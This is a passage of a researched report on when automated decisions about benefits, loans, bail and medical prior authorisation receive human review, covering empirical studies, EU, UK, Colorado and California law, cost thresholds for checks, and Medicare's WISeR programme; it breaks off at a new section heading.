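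Some critics of artificial empathy argue that human empathy is valuable because the effort it takes shows the recipient that she matters. Wenger and colleagues found partial support for this. The more effort participants saw in a reply, the better they felt about it, and in two of the studies the link was significantly stronger for human replies. But participants also thought the AI had put in more effort than the people had. They may have been answering as if the AI were a person, or reacting to longer and more careful text.

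No one in these experiments had a decision to make. The results are relevant to whether a claimant feels heard, which is one reason to involve a person, but they are very little evidence of whether the listener would restore her benefit.

### Sympathy and precedent in a judge's decision

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested GPT-4o's decisions on a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, which earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Of these two factors, only precedent should legally have affected the ruling.

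GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, the opposite of the judges' decisions. Posner and Saran reworded their instructions to make the model respond more like the judges, but this did not work. They concluded that the model was a "formalist judge", one who applies the legal rules and ignores everything else.

This gives only limited support to the argument for human reviewers. The judges responded to sympathy, but the law students who also took part in the earlier experiment made decisions that resembled GPT-4o's, so being human was evidently not enough to produce that response. It may come with experience on the bench, or with the kind of person who becomes a judge. The human evidence is also thin, because 31 judges spread over four versions leaves about eight for each.

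It is also unclear whether the judges did well. According to a *Washington Post* commentary, which the law school reproduces in *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the result could show either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom. People who believe in mercy will lean towards wisdom, while those who worry that officials feel most for people like themselves will see bias. The experiment measured only whether sympathy changed the outcome, so it can't show whether it should have.

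For most appeals, it matters more whether a model gives proper weight to circumstances that the law recognises. GPT-4o disregarded a legally irrelevant appeal for sympathy, but this does not suggest that it would ignore the invented claimant's discharge letter. If anything, a decision-maker that follows the rules closely should accept the letter wherever the rules allow it. The result is more worrying for a claimant whose brother has died and who has no excuse that the rules recognise.

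In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of their work, Posner and Saran argue that AI should support judges and that, by its nature, it cannot reproduce everything judges do. Their experiment cannot establish a limit on AI in general, because it tested one model, GPT-4o, which newer models have replaced. In a later lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner still thought language models were unlikely to replace human judges soon.

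*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares the criminal sentences chosen by models with those chosen by human judges. Every model strayed less from the judges' average than the judges did, which the paper takes as a sign that well-instructed models could sentence more accurately. This is good evidence that models are consistent but weak evidence that they weigh circumstances properly. The average is an odd standard for accuracy, because a model that always chose a middling sentence would score well however little attention it paid to the defendant.

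### How far magistrates individualise

The other half of the premise is that people judge each case on its own merits. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After a short hearing with a prosecutor and a public defender, the magistrate either released the defendant on a promise to return or required money first. The researchers tested how well a small decision tree could reproduce each magistrate's choices. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has earlier warrants, and these trees used at most five questions per case.

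For each magistrate, the researchers first generated every small tree that fitted the decisions about as well as the best one. In about 18% of the cases, none of the magistrate's trees matched the decision. The researchers set these "unexplainable" cases aside and fitted a new tree to the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions.

That figure makes the magistrates look more mechanical than they were. The researchers calculated it after removing the decisions that trees could not predict. Before that, the best tree for each magistrate matched about 60% to 99% of decisions, with a median of 78%. The main text reports no test on new cases. Magistrates also refused release without payment in 82.5% of the original cases, so always refusing would have matched most of their decisions. The researchers partly address this with a measure that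 weights releases and refusals equally, on which one magistrate's tree still scored 93%.

The study shows that individual facts rarely changed the result enough to break the pattern. Even a perfect match between predictions and decisions would not prove that a magistrate had ignored the individual, because a magistrate can listen carefully to a defendant's whole story and still reach the result that age and criminal record would have predicted.

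The unexplainable cases are the most useful for a discussion of appeals. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of them, and every one involved either an error in the data or information the magistrate had that was missing from the database. One defendant had missed an earlier court date because he was in custody elsewhere, which is nearly the same excuse as the invented claimant's. Two other defendants faced the same charge of family assault, but the magistrate released only one without payment because the other's attack had been much more severe. So people in Harris County did consider context in a minority of cases, for reasons that usually sound sensible. The written reasons don't prove why the magistrate made each decision, since people can supply reasons afterwards.

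The magistrates were less impressive when compared with one another. Given two cases with similar records, the same magistrate reached the same result about 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Removing each magistrate's least typical decisions probably made each one look more consistent than they are, but 55% agreement between magistrates is still low. Unrecorded details could explain the gap only if they differed systematically between magistrates. The trees for two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger, so a young defendant's chance of going home may have depended on which magistrate was sitting.

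### Whether a human makes the process seem fairer

People might still consider a process fairer if a human is involved, whatever the human adds. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied this using a system that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They first interviewed 21 people who let their homes to tourists. Thirteen judged how benevolent the process was by whether a person took part in it. Twenty cared about the basis for the decision, and wanted to know which rule they had broken and on what evidence. One asked "where is the proof" when imagining an accusation based on a small flat and a neighbour's complaint.

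The researchers then showed 223 online participants a scenario in which either the software sent the warning letter by itself or a civil servant considered its output and made the final decision. Participants rated the process on a scale from −3 to +3. They thought it much more competent when a civil servant made the decision. Perceived benevolence also rose, from −1.68 to −0.49, but participants still found the process somewhat uncaring. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that this may be because people have no alternative to a public authority, or because participants felt the warning was too harsh.

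Benevolence mattered less than the empathy argument would predict. When the researchers considered all the ratings together, people who thought the process competent and honest also thought it fair, but perceived benevolence made no significant difference. This suggests that people want a human in the process more because they expect a better decision than because they expect kindness.

The person's role seems to matter too. Two earlier studies had found no significant improvement when a human only supervised the software. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) varied the role and asked 1,598 people in the United States to rate the fairness of procedures for choosing where police should search people, admitting pupils to schools and placing refugees. On a seven-point scale, a procedure in which an official always made a separate analysis alongside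 the algorithm's scored 5.20, compared with 4.89 for a purely human procedure, 4.84 for one in which the official usually just relied on the algorithm, and 4.64 for a fully automated one.

These differences are small, and every procedure scored above the middle of the scale. Participants rated the human and the machine about equally accurate but found the machine less fair, so fear of mistakes does not fully explain the objection to full automation. Their fairness ratings did not differ significantly between an official who did all the work and one who mostly followed the algorithm. This is more troubling for anyone who relies on public opinion to keep the safeguard effective, because an agency could keep its reputation for fairness with an official who seldom looks at a case and would do little for a claimant whose file is wrong.

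In both experiments, participants judged a process that was described to them and had nothing at stake. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, they also did not know how any decision had turned out. Someone who has just lost an income may judge differently.

### Facts that never reach the file

Most of the models in these experiments are already out of date, and their successors may handle a claimant's circumstances better. But any system that sees only the file, however capable, must treat two people with identical files the same way or choose between them at random.

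Suppose an agency holds 100 files marked "did not attend, no reply", of which 80 belong to people who ignored the letter and 20 to people who never saw it. Stopping all the payments would wrong 20 people, while stopping none would mean continuing to pay 80 who broke the rule. A very good system could work out which mistake does less harm, but it could not pick out the 20. Greater capability helps while the files still contain unused clues, such as a claimant's nine years without a missed appointment. Once a system has used all the clues, only new information can reduce the errors further.

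The same is true of an officer who reads only the file. The Harris County magistrates learned that a defendant had been in custody elsewhere because he told them at a hearing, while the researchers' trees used only the court's database. That comparison shows the value of the hearing but not that a person had to conduct it, since a language model with a transcript might have used the same fact.

A model could also look for missing facts by detecting that a silent claimant's file is ambiguous and trying to contact her. She might tell it things she would not tell an officer, since Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite research suggesting that people disclose more to a machine. But somebody has to design the system to ask, and the question has to reach her. Another letter to the invented claimant's home would have gone unopened, like the first.

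Information can also get lost after it arrives. In one Harris County case, someone had ticked two incompatible boxes on the bail form, and the database recorded a release that the magistrate had argued against in the notes. A program that read only the database would have had no sign of the mistake, but one that also read the notes might have caught it. A reviewer, whether a person or a machine, has much the same problem if an agency reduces a claimant's letter to a category such as "medical, unverified" before anyone decides her appeal.

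## Which decisions carry a legal right to human review

The EU, the UK, Colorado and California have each created a right to human review of some automated decisions, but it can be hard to tell which ones qualify. In the EU, the UK and California, that depends mainly on whether a person took part in the decision. In Colorado, it depends on whether the software's output affected the result, so an organisation can't avoid review just by giving an employee a minor role in the decision.

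### The European Union

The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

An organisation may automate such a decision only if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must provide its own safeguards, so a benefit claimant's rights may depend heavily on her country's legislation.

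The organisation normally has a month to answer a request, and can take two more months if the request is complex. National data protection authorities can fine the organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The person can also go to court.

Sometimes it is unclear who made a decision. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score for her. When she asked about the score, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

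The Court wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then escape Article 22 because it had refused nobody, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. But the ruling sets no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. A lender that nearly always follows the score clearly does, but one that also studies bank statements and interviews applicants may not.

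Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU, which represents member governments, then circulated a new version, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), for discussion on 27 February. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), this version appears to have dropped the changes to Article 22. The existing text stays in force unless Parliament and the Council both adopt a new one.

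The EU's AI Act adds human oversight duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess creditworthiness, sift job applicants or determine eligibility for public benefits, but these duties don't give a refused applicant the right to demand a review. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them and override their output. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

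Article 86 gives the applicant a right only to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, it covers decisions that a person made based on a system's output. If a recruiter rejects a job applicant after reading a program's ranking, the applicant could therefore be entitled to an explanation but not to a review of the decision.

Organisations were due to comply with Articles 14 and 26 from August 2026. On 7 May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the act, but it relies on the high-risk classification in the postponed chapter, so applicants may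 struggle to use it before the new dates.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British lender no longer has to fit its automated refusals into one of three exceptions. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data, and the new articles do not apply to decisions made before they came into force.

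Wiggin's *Automated decision making* explains that the new articles apply only to significant decisions in which no human takes a meaningful part. For these decisions, the part of the 2025 act headed *Data protection and privacy* requires the organisation to give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The organisation has one month to reply, with a possible two more, as with the invented claimant's request. The regulator can fine organisations that don't comply, and the person can go to court.

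The government can also change which decisions qualify without a new act of Parliament. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation which kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. A minister could stop employers from relying on token reviewers, or declare that a brief check is enough.

Most of the detail comes from the ICO's guidance of 31 March 2026, which was still a draft in mid-2026. Under the draft, the same decision can have a significant effect on some people but not on others. For example, freezing a bank account might inconvenience one customer but leave another unable to buy food. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO encourages organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently tell who would be significantly affected.

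The draft also excludes systems that only apply rules a person has already set, such as a payment terminal that rejects certain types of card. The invented agency could argue that this exclusion covers its program, because officials chose the seven-day limit and the program only counted the days. The claimant could answer that the program also drew a conclusion about why she had not replied when it classed her as uncooperative. Her answer seems better, but a regulator or court might disagree. The Australian cancellations showed that a simple rule can take away a person's income just as effectively as a statistical model can, so the exclusion is risky for people in her position.

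### Colorado

Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law replaces a 2024 AI law that the state never put into practice, and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits.

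The person's rights depend on whether the software "materially influenced" a decision that went against them. To meet this test, the software's output must have been more than a minimal factor and must have affected the outcome, for example through a score, ranking or recommendation. The test is the same whether or not a person also took part in the decision.

If someone who qualifies asks, the organisation must explain how to correct false personal data and offer "meaningful human review" and reconsideration. Under the act, the organisation must choose a reviewer who has the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, is trained for the task, considers the relevant primary evidence that is available, and does not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limits, the kinds of data that went into it, and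 the main factors behind the output.

This definition is demanding, but the organisation has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. The act also sets no deadline for the review, although the organisation must tell the person about the decision and their rights within 30 days.

The applicant cannot sue under the act. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action. For the first year, the legislature set aside $46,190 for the attorney general's department, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff time, the department is unlikely to pursue many individual refusals.

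The act also has large exemptions. Its review rules don't apply to most health insurers and health-care providers, except when they act as employers, so refusals of treatment fall largely under separate laws on clinician sign-off. Other insurers count as complying if they are subject to Colorado's existing law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms. Fraud-prevention technology is also exempt. The act names public benefits, but it places duties only on a "person doing business in Colorado" and does not state whether that includes a state benefits agency. A private contractor that runs a benefits system is more clearly covered.

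US benefit claimants do have older protections. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state could stop welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it decided that a hearing after payments stopped was enough for disability benefits. An American in the invented claimant's position would therefore probably get a hearing, but only after losing her income.

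The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt detailed rules. Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots* reports that the department initially proposed two standards for material influence. On 6 October the department published a revised draft, which would presume material influence whenever the output was about the person, the decision-maker looked at it, and the decision matched it. An organisation could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that its employee had independently reviewed substantial information.

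The US Chamber of Commerce wants the department to drop that trigger. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on the Chamber's behalf that the trigger treats correlation as causation, because a trained employee may independently reach the same conclusion as the software. A simple calculation supports his argument. If an employee and a program each get nine in ten yes-or-no decisions right, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree 82% of the time without influencing each other.

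But the presumption determines only who has to produce evidence, and the organisation knows what its employee read. An applicant would find it almost impossible to prove that the employee had relied on a score. Even if the presumption is wrong in a particular case, the organisation only has to keep some extra records or carry out one more review.

The act requires a reviewer to be trained, have authority to override the decision, look at primary evidence and not default to the output. Crenshaw also objects that the draft asks too much of reviewers, but counts only the first two of these requirements. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the August version of the rules would have made review a staffed and documented process. At the department's hearing on 26 October, the privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

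It is also unclear how strictly the state will enforce the law at first. Crenshaw quotes the department as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026 and that enforcement is suspended. But the legislature has since replaced that law, and the October draft keeps the start date of 1 January 2027, so organisations would be unwise to count on a delay.

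### California

California's regulations take effect on the same day as Colorado's act but use a test closer to the European one. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only when software "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

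If nobody meets that standard, the business must let people either opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. The business chooses which to offer. An opt-out could help someone who knows in advance that software will misread her record, but most people find out that something is wrong only after a refusal, when an appeal would be more useful. The business need not offer either option for certain tools that only assess how well someone would do a job or course, provided that the tools work and do not unlawfully discriminate.

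California's regulations cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but not insurance or public benefits. They also apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers, such as those with more than about $28 million in annual revenue or the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households. Colorado has no size limit. California's privacy agency and attorney general enforce its regulations.

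### One refused loan under three laws

Suppose a man applies online for a small personal loan. A credit agency's program scores him 41 out of 100 because his record includes an unpaid debt that belongs to someone with the same name. The lender's system recommends refusing anyone who scores below 50. An employee opens his application, glances at the score for ten seconds and clicks "refuse".

In the EU, the ten-second click should not count as human involvement, so Article 22 of the GDPR applies to the loan refusal. The lender can probably rely on the contract exception, but the man can still demand human intervention, explain that the debt isn't his and contest the decision. Under the SCHUFA ruling, he also has a claim against the credit agency because the lender relied heavily on its score. It makes sense for him to pursue both the lender and the agency, since the agency can correct the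 score but only the lender can grant the loan.

Now suppose the employee spent half an hour on the application, read the man's payslips and bank statements, and refused because the debt looked real. The mistake and the harm to the man are the same, but the refusal is no longer solely automated, and the score may no longer count as a decision either. He could still use the GDPR's general right to have false data corrected, but that doesn't oblige the lender to reconsider the loan.

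The EU has largely closed this gap for consumer loans. Under a 2023 directive on consumer credit, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a borrower can ask the lender for an explanation and a review whenever the creditworthiness assessment relied wholly or partly on automated processing of personal data. The directive gives rejected job applicants no equivalent right.

In the UK, the ten-second click would very likely fail the ICO's test of meaningful involvement. The 2025 act also requires anyone applying that test to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and this one relied on it almost entirely. The man would therefore get all four safeguards, though he would get none after the half-hour review. He should have an answer within a month, or three months in a complex case. His claim against the credit agency is also weaker than in the EU, because the Court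 of Justice decided the SCHUFA case after Brexit, so British courts do not have to follow it.

Colorado's law would clearly cover the ten-second refusal. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) treats any extension of credit, even an instalment plan, as a lending service. Under the October draft, the presumption would also apply to the half-hour refusal, because the employee saw the score and the refusal matched it. The lender might rebut the presumption by showing what else the employee had read, so careful human work can take a case outside Colorado's law as well, but the lender has to produce the evidence.

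The man could then ask for the false debt to be removed from his record, even though a lender's data is often exempt from Colorado's general privacy law, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) notes. He couldn't demand a correction of the score itself, because the act excludes scores and predictions, so he would need the review to get a new decision. The lender might reply that a review isn't commercially reasonable because half an hour of a trained employee's time costs more than such a small loan would earn. If the attorney general's office didn't take up his case, he would have no way under the act to challenge that answer.

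A person is more likely to qualify for human review in Colorado than in the UK, but those who qualify in the UK have a stronger right to it.

### The nominal human

British regulators have long held that, on paper, cursory human approval of an automated decision does not remove the right to human review. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes guidance under which a decision that a person merely "rubber-stamped" falls under Article 22, and reviewers must not routinely apply whatever the system recommends.

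In practice, the organisation classifies its own process. If the lender records the refusal as a human decision, it will not tell the applicant that he can ask for human intervention. He receives a letter that names an employee but does not say how long she spent on his case. To claim his right, he would have to suspect that he has it and then persuade the lender, a regulator or a court that her involvement was not meaningful, and most applicants for a small loan will give up well before that.

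There is some evidence that organisations misjudge this. A&O Shearman's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations* summarises the regulator's discussions with more than 30 employers about recruitment software, and reports that they often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Neither finding shows that employers add token reviewers on purpose to escape the law, since an employer may sincerely believe that its busy recruiters are checking the software's rankings.

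According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, UK employers have two lawful options. They can accept that their process is solely automated and provide the safeguards, or redesign it so that a person is meaningfully involved. The second option may well produce better decisions, but it removes the applicant's right to a review afterwards, even when the employer acts in good faith.

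That is a defect in the test. The employee who spent half an hour on the loan application did her job well but had no way of knowing that the debt belonged to someone else. A law that withdraws the right to review because she was careful seems to be based on the assumption that a careful person would have found the mistake.

Lawmakers have a reason to limit which decisions carry a right to human review. Software now plays some part in a large share of decisions about people, and extending the right to all of them would be expensive and would take reviewers' time away from the worst cases. Colorado keeps its wider test manageable by excluding low-stakes decisions and tools that only prepare information for a person to read.

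The exclusion for tools that prepare information may become a serious gap as caseworkers use language models to read more of their files for them. Colorado's act excludes tools that people use "solely to summarize" or organise information for human review. If a claimant there lost her benefit because a model's summary left out her hospital stay, she would probably have no right to review. In the UK, she would have to argue that the caseworker took no meaningful part in a decision the caseworker wrote and signed. She might succeed if the caseworker never opened the file, but she would first have to find out that a model had written the summary.

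## Sending selected cases to a person before the decision takes effect

Most of these rights begin only after a refusal, when the money or treatment may already have stopped. An organisation can prevent some of that harm by having a person check a decision before it takes effect, but it rarely has enough staff to check every case properly. It has to choose which cases a person sees, and a poor choice leaves the worst mistakes unchecked.

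### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. Let p be the chance that the software's decision is wrong, q the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong decision, L the harm that a wrong decision does, and r the cost of the review. The check prevents harm only if the decision is wrong and the reviewer notices, so on average it prevents harm worth p × q × L. The organisation should send the case to a person when

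p × q × L > r, which is the same as p > r / (q × L).

Suppose the invented benefits agency puts the harm of wrongly stopping a benefit at £5,000, counting lost income, rent arrears and the debts that follow. A check takes £40 of an officer's time and catches 60% of mistakes. The threshold for checking a case is then £40 / (0.6 × £5,000), or about a 1.3% chance of error. An officer should therefore check even a decision that the software rates 98% likely to be correct.

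By this standard, a rule that sends officers only the cases where the software is less than 90% confident is far too lax. With the same officers, the rule would make sense only if a wrongful stop did about £670 of harm.

Which refusals a lender checks depends on whose losses it counts. A lender that wrongly refuses a small loan may lose £150 in profit, while the applicant goes without a car repair and perhaps loses a job. If the lender counts only its own loss, it will check a refusal only when the chance of a mistake exceeds 44%.

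The threshold also rises as reviewers catch fewer mistakes, to 2.7% if they catch 30% of them and 8% if they catch 10%. An agency with careless reviewers could therefore use the formula to justify checking fewer cases, when it would do better to improve the checks. Suppose that reading the file alone costs £10 and catches 5% of mistakes, while the £40 check includes telephone calls. For a decision with a 5% chance of being wrong, reading the file prevents £12.50 of harm on average, and the £40 check prevents £150.

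Reviewers can introduce mistakes too. If they wrongly reverse 2% of correct decisions and each wrong reversal costs £2,000, each check costs nearly £40 more on average and the threshold roughly doubles, to 2.6%.

### Ways of choosing cases

An organisation seldom knows these numbers for a particular case, so it has to rely on indirect signs. Low confidence is one sign of a likely mistake. If a lender refuses everyone who scores below 50, an applicant with 49 might have passed with slightly different data, while an applicant with 12 almost certainly would not. This method takes little extra work because the software already produces the score, but it works only if the software's confidence is well calibrated.

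High stakes are a sign of a large L. An agency might require an officer to approve every decision to stop a benefit completely and let software handle small deductions. This rule protects people even when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision. But in an agency where most decisions could leave someone unable to pay rent, it would send nearly every case to an officer.

Signs of vulnerability, such as serious illness or homelessness, suggest that a decision could do more harm and is more likely to be mistaken. Someone in hospital suffers more from losing an income and is more likely to have missed a letter for a good reason. However, the agency can act only on what it has recorded, and a claimant may not want to tell a benefits office about a violent partner. In the invented case, the file did contain such a sign, because the claimant was receiving a disability benefit.

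If these methods select more cases than the staff can handle, the agency should start with those where p × q × L is largest. Hurrying through all of them would lower q.

### Confident mistakes

A confidence rule tends to miss mistakes caused by facts that aren't in the file, because the model calculates its confidence from the file alone. A model trained on the agency's past decisions may also have learned to be overconfident.

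Suppose the agency stops payments on all 100 files marked "did not attend, no reply". Of these, 20 belong to people who never saw the letter, but only one of the 20 appeals and wins. The agency's records would show one mistake in 100, so a model trained on them would estimate the chance of a mistake at 1%. That is below the 1.3% threshold, so no officer would see any of the files. The true chance is 20%, and checking each file would cost £40 and prevent about £600 of harm on average.

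Random checks can expose this, provided the officer telephones people. In a random sample of 50 such cases, an officer who catches 60% of mistakes would find about six wrongful stops. Based on its records, the agency would have expected fewer than one. The checks would cost £2,000, less than the harm of a single wrongful stop. The agency would still have to act on the result, for instance by sending every file of this type to an officer.

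### How German lenders divide their cases

In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) examined how German banks divide consumer loan decisions between software and staff. They held a round table with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The study covered loans of up to about €1 million; banks involve people more in larger loans.

The banks' software combines a customer's income, spending and payment history with an outside credit score, usually from SCHUFA, and shows a coloured light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so the loan officer passes the application to a risk analyst. The analyst considers further criteria and can decide largely independently of the software.

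The yellow light is a confidence rule, and Züger and colleagues recommend that designers in other fields consider something similar. But a bank adviser they interviewed described a case that the rule would miss. A man had accepted severance pay because he was about to retire. The money would easily last the ten months until his pension started, but the software recorded him as having no income. The adviser said that a system without that information would always refuse him. He would get a red light, and only an adviser who understood his situation could overrule it.

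Another banker described a home loan for parents on parental leave, which the bank handled manually after an employee argued that their situation made sense. Exceptions like these depend on an employee noticing that the form has no place for an important fact. When a customer applies through an app, nobody is there to notice, and one expert complained that online applications have no free-text box. If the bank added one and had a person read the entries, applicants could ask for a check before the bank refuses them. Many people whom the bank should refuse would also fill it in, so the bank would need staff to read every entry.

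Discretion can also hurt customers. One adviser described colleagues who turned down business from an industry because an earlier customer in it had defaulted. The study did not compare outcomes with and without staff intervention, so it can't show whether the bankers' departures from the software did more good than harm. Some bankers also overestimated the software, calling it AI, although managers explained that it followed fixed rules.

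### Software that may approve but not refuse

Cases can also be selected by outcome. Under a one-sided rule, software may approve a request by itself, but only a person may refuse it, however high the software's confidence score. The argument is that a wrong refusal harms the applicant, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer or agency, which can usually bear the loss more easily. The rule also saves time, because if software can approve 80 requests out of 100, staff examine only the other 20.

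A reviewer who sees only the cases software did not approve may come to expect a refusal. A wrong approval can also harm the applicant, particularly if it leads to an unnecessary operation.

The rule is well established in US health insurance, where many treatments require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer's approval before the patient receives them. *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, cites a federal regulation for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The regulation requires a physician or another professional with suitable expertise to review a refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it. Some plans told CMS that they approve requests almost instantly when the criteria are very clear.

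### Medicare's experiment

Medicare insures Americans who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Under traditional Medicare, the government pays for treatment directly and has seldom required approval in advance. In January 2026, CMS began to change this in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington with a programme called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). CMS hired a technology company in each state to review requests for approval, and plans to run the programme until the end of 2031.

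Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that the programme covers 13 services the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including a spinal injection for back pain. Tahir describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for his injections and had to make an extra trip because he lacked approval.

CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that the agency wants "auto-approvals" wherever possible, but that a clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can treat a patient without requesting approval first, but a company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

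In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* attributes these figures to *Washington Post* reporting on Cohere Health, the Texas vendor. Of every 38 requests that weren't approved at first, 22 were approved later, which suggests that the physicians were not simply signing refusals. The software wasn't necessarily wrong in those 22 cases. It may have passed doubtful requests to a physician, as CMS intended, or the patients' doctors may have sent better records in the meantime. The figures also don't show how many of the remaining 16 refusals were correct.

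Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cautions that the figures come from one state over a short period. Approval rates in Medicare Advantage often exceed 90% but vary by service, and a lower rate is unsurprising in a programme that targets services CMS thinks doctors overuse.

A lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, forced CMS to release records. Cohen (2026) introduced the first batch in September in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. According to EFF, two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. Vendors are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days.

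In October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) released over 800 more pages of records in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, including CMS's warnings to four of the six vendors. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that 459 New Jersey cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. CMS had learned that the Arizona vendor had sent no decision letters, and it questioned Virtix about blank letters and its pattern of refusals. The New Jersey vendor took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona vendor called its problems technical and said they had not affected clinical review.

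As Hanson points out, the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary treatment. They do show a gap in the one-sided rule, which requires a clinician to review a request before it is refused, but not when it is delayed. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two. A patient can therefore wait six weeks in pain without the rule requiring a clinician to look at the request.

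Even automatic approval did not guarantee prompt treatment. About a month before the launch, the Ohio vendor, Innovaccer, told CMS that it would approve every request until its software was finished. The one-sided rule allows this because approvals need no human review. Yet in March an Ohio provider complained that it had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that goes on Medicare's bill and had to cancel operations in the meantime.

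CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes another gap, in which a vendor can dismiss a request for a reason such as an invalid Medicare number without anyone considering whether the patient needs the treatment. The doctor then has to submit a new request.

### Paying the company that refuses

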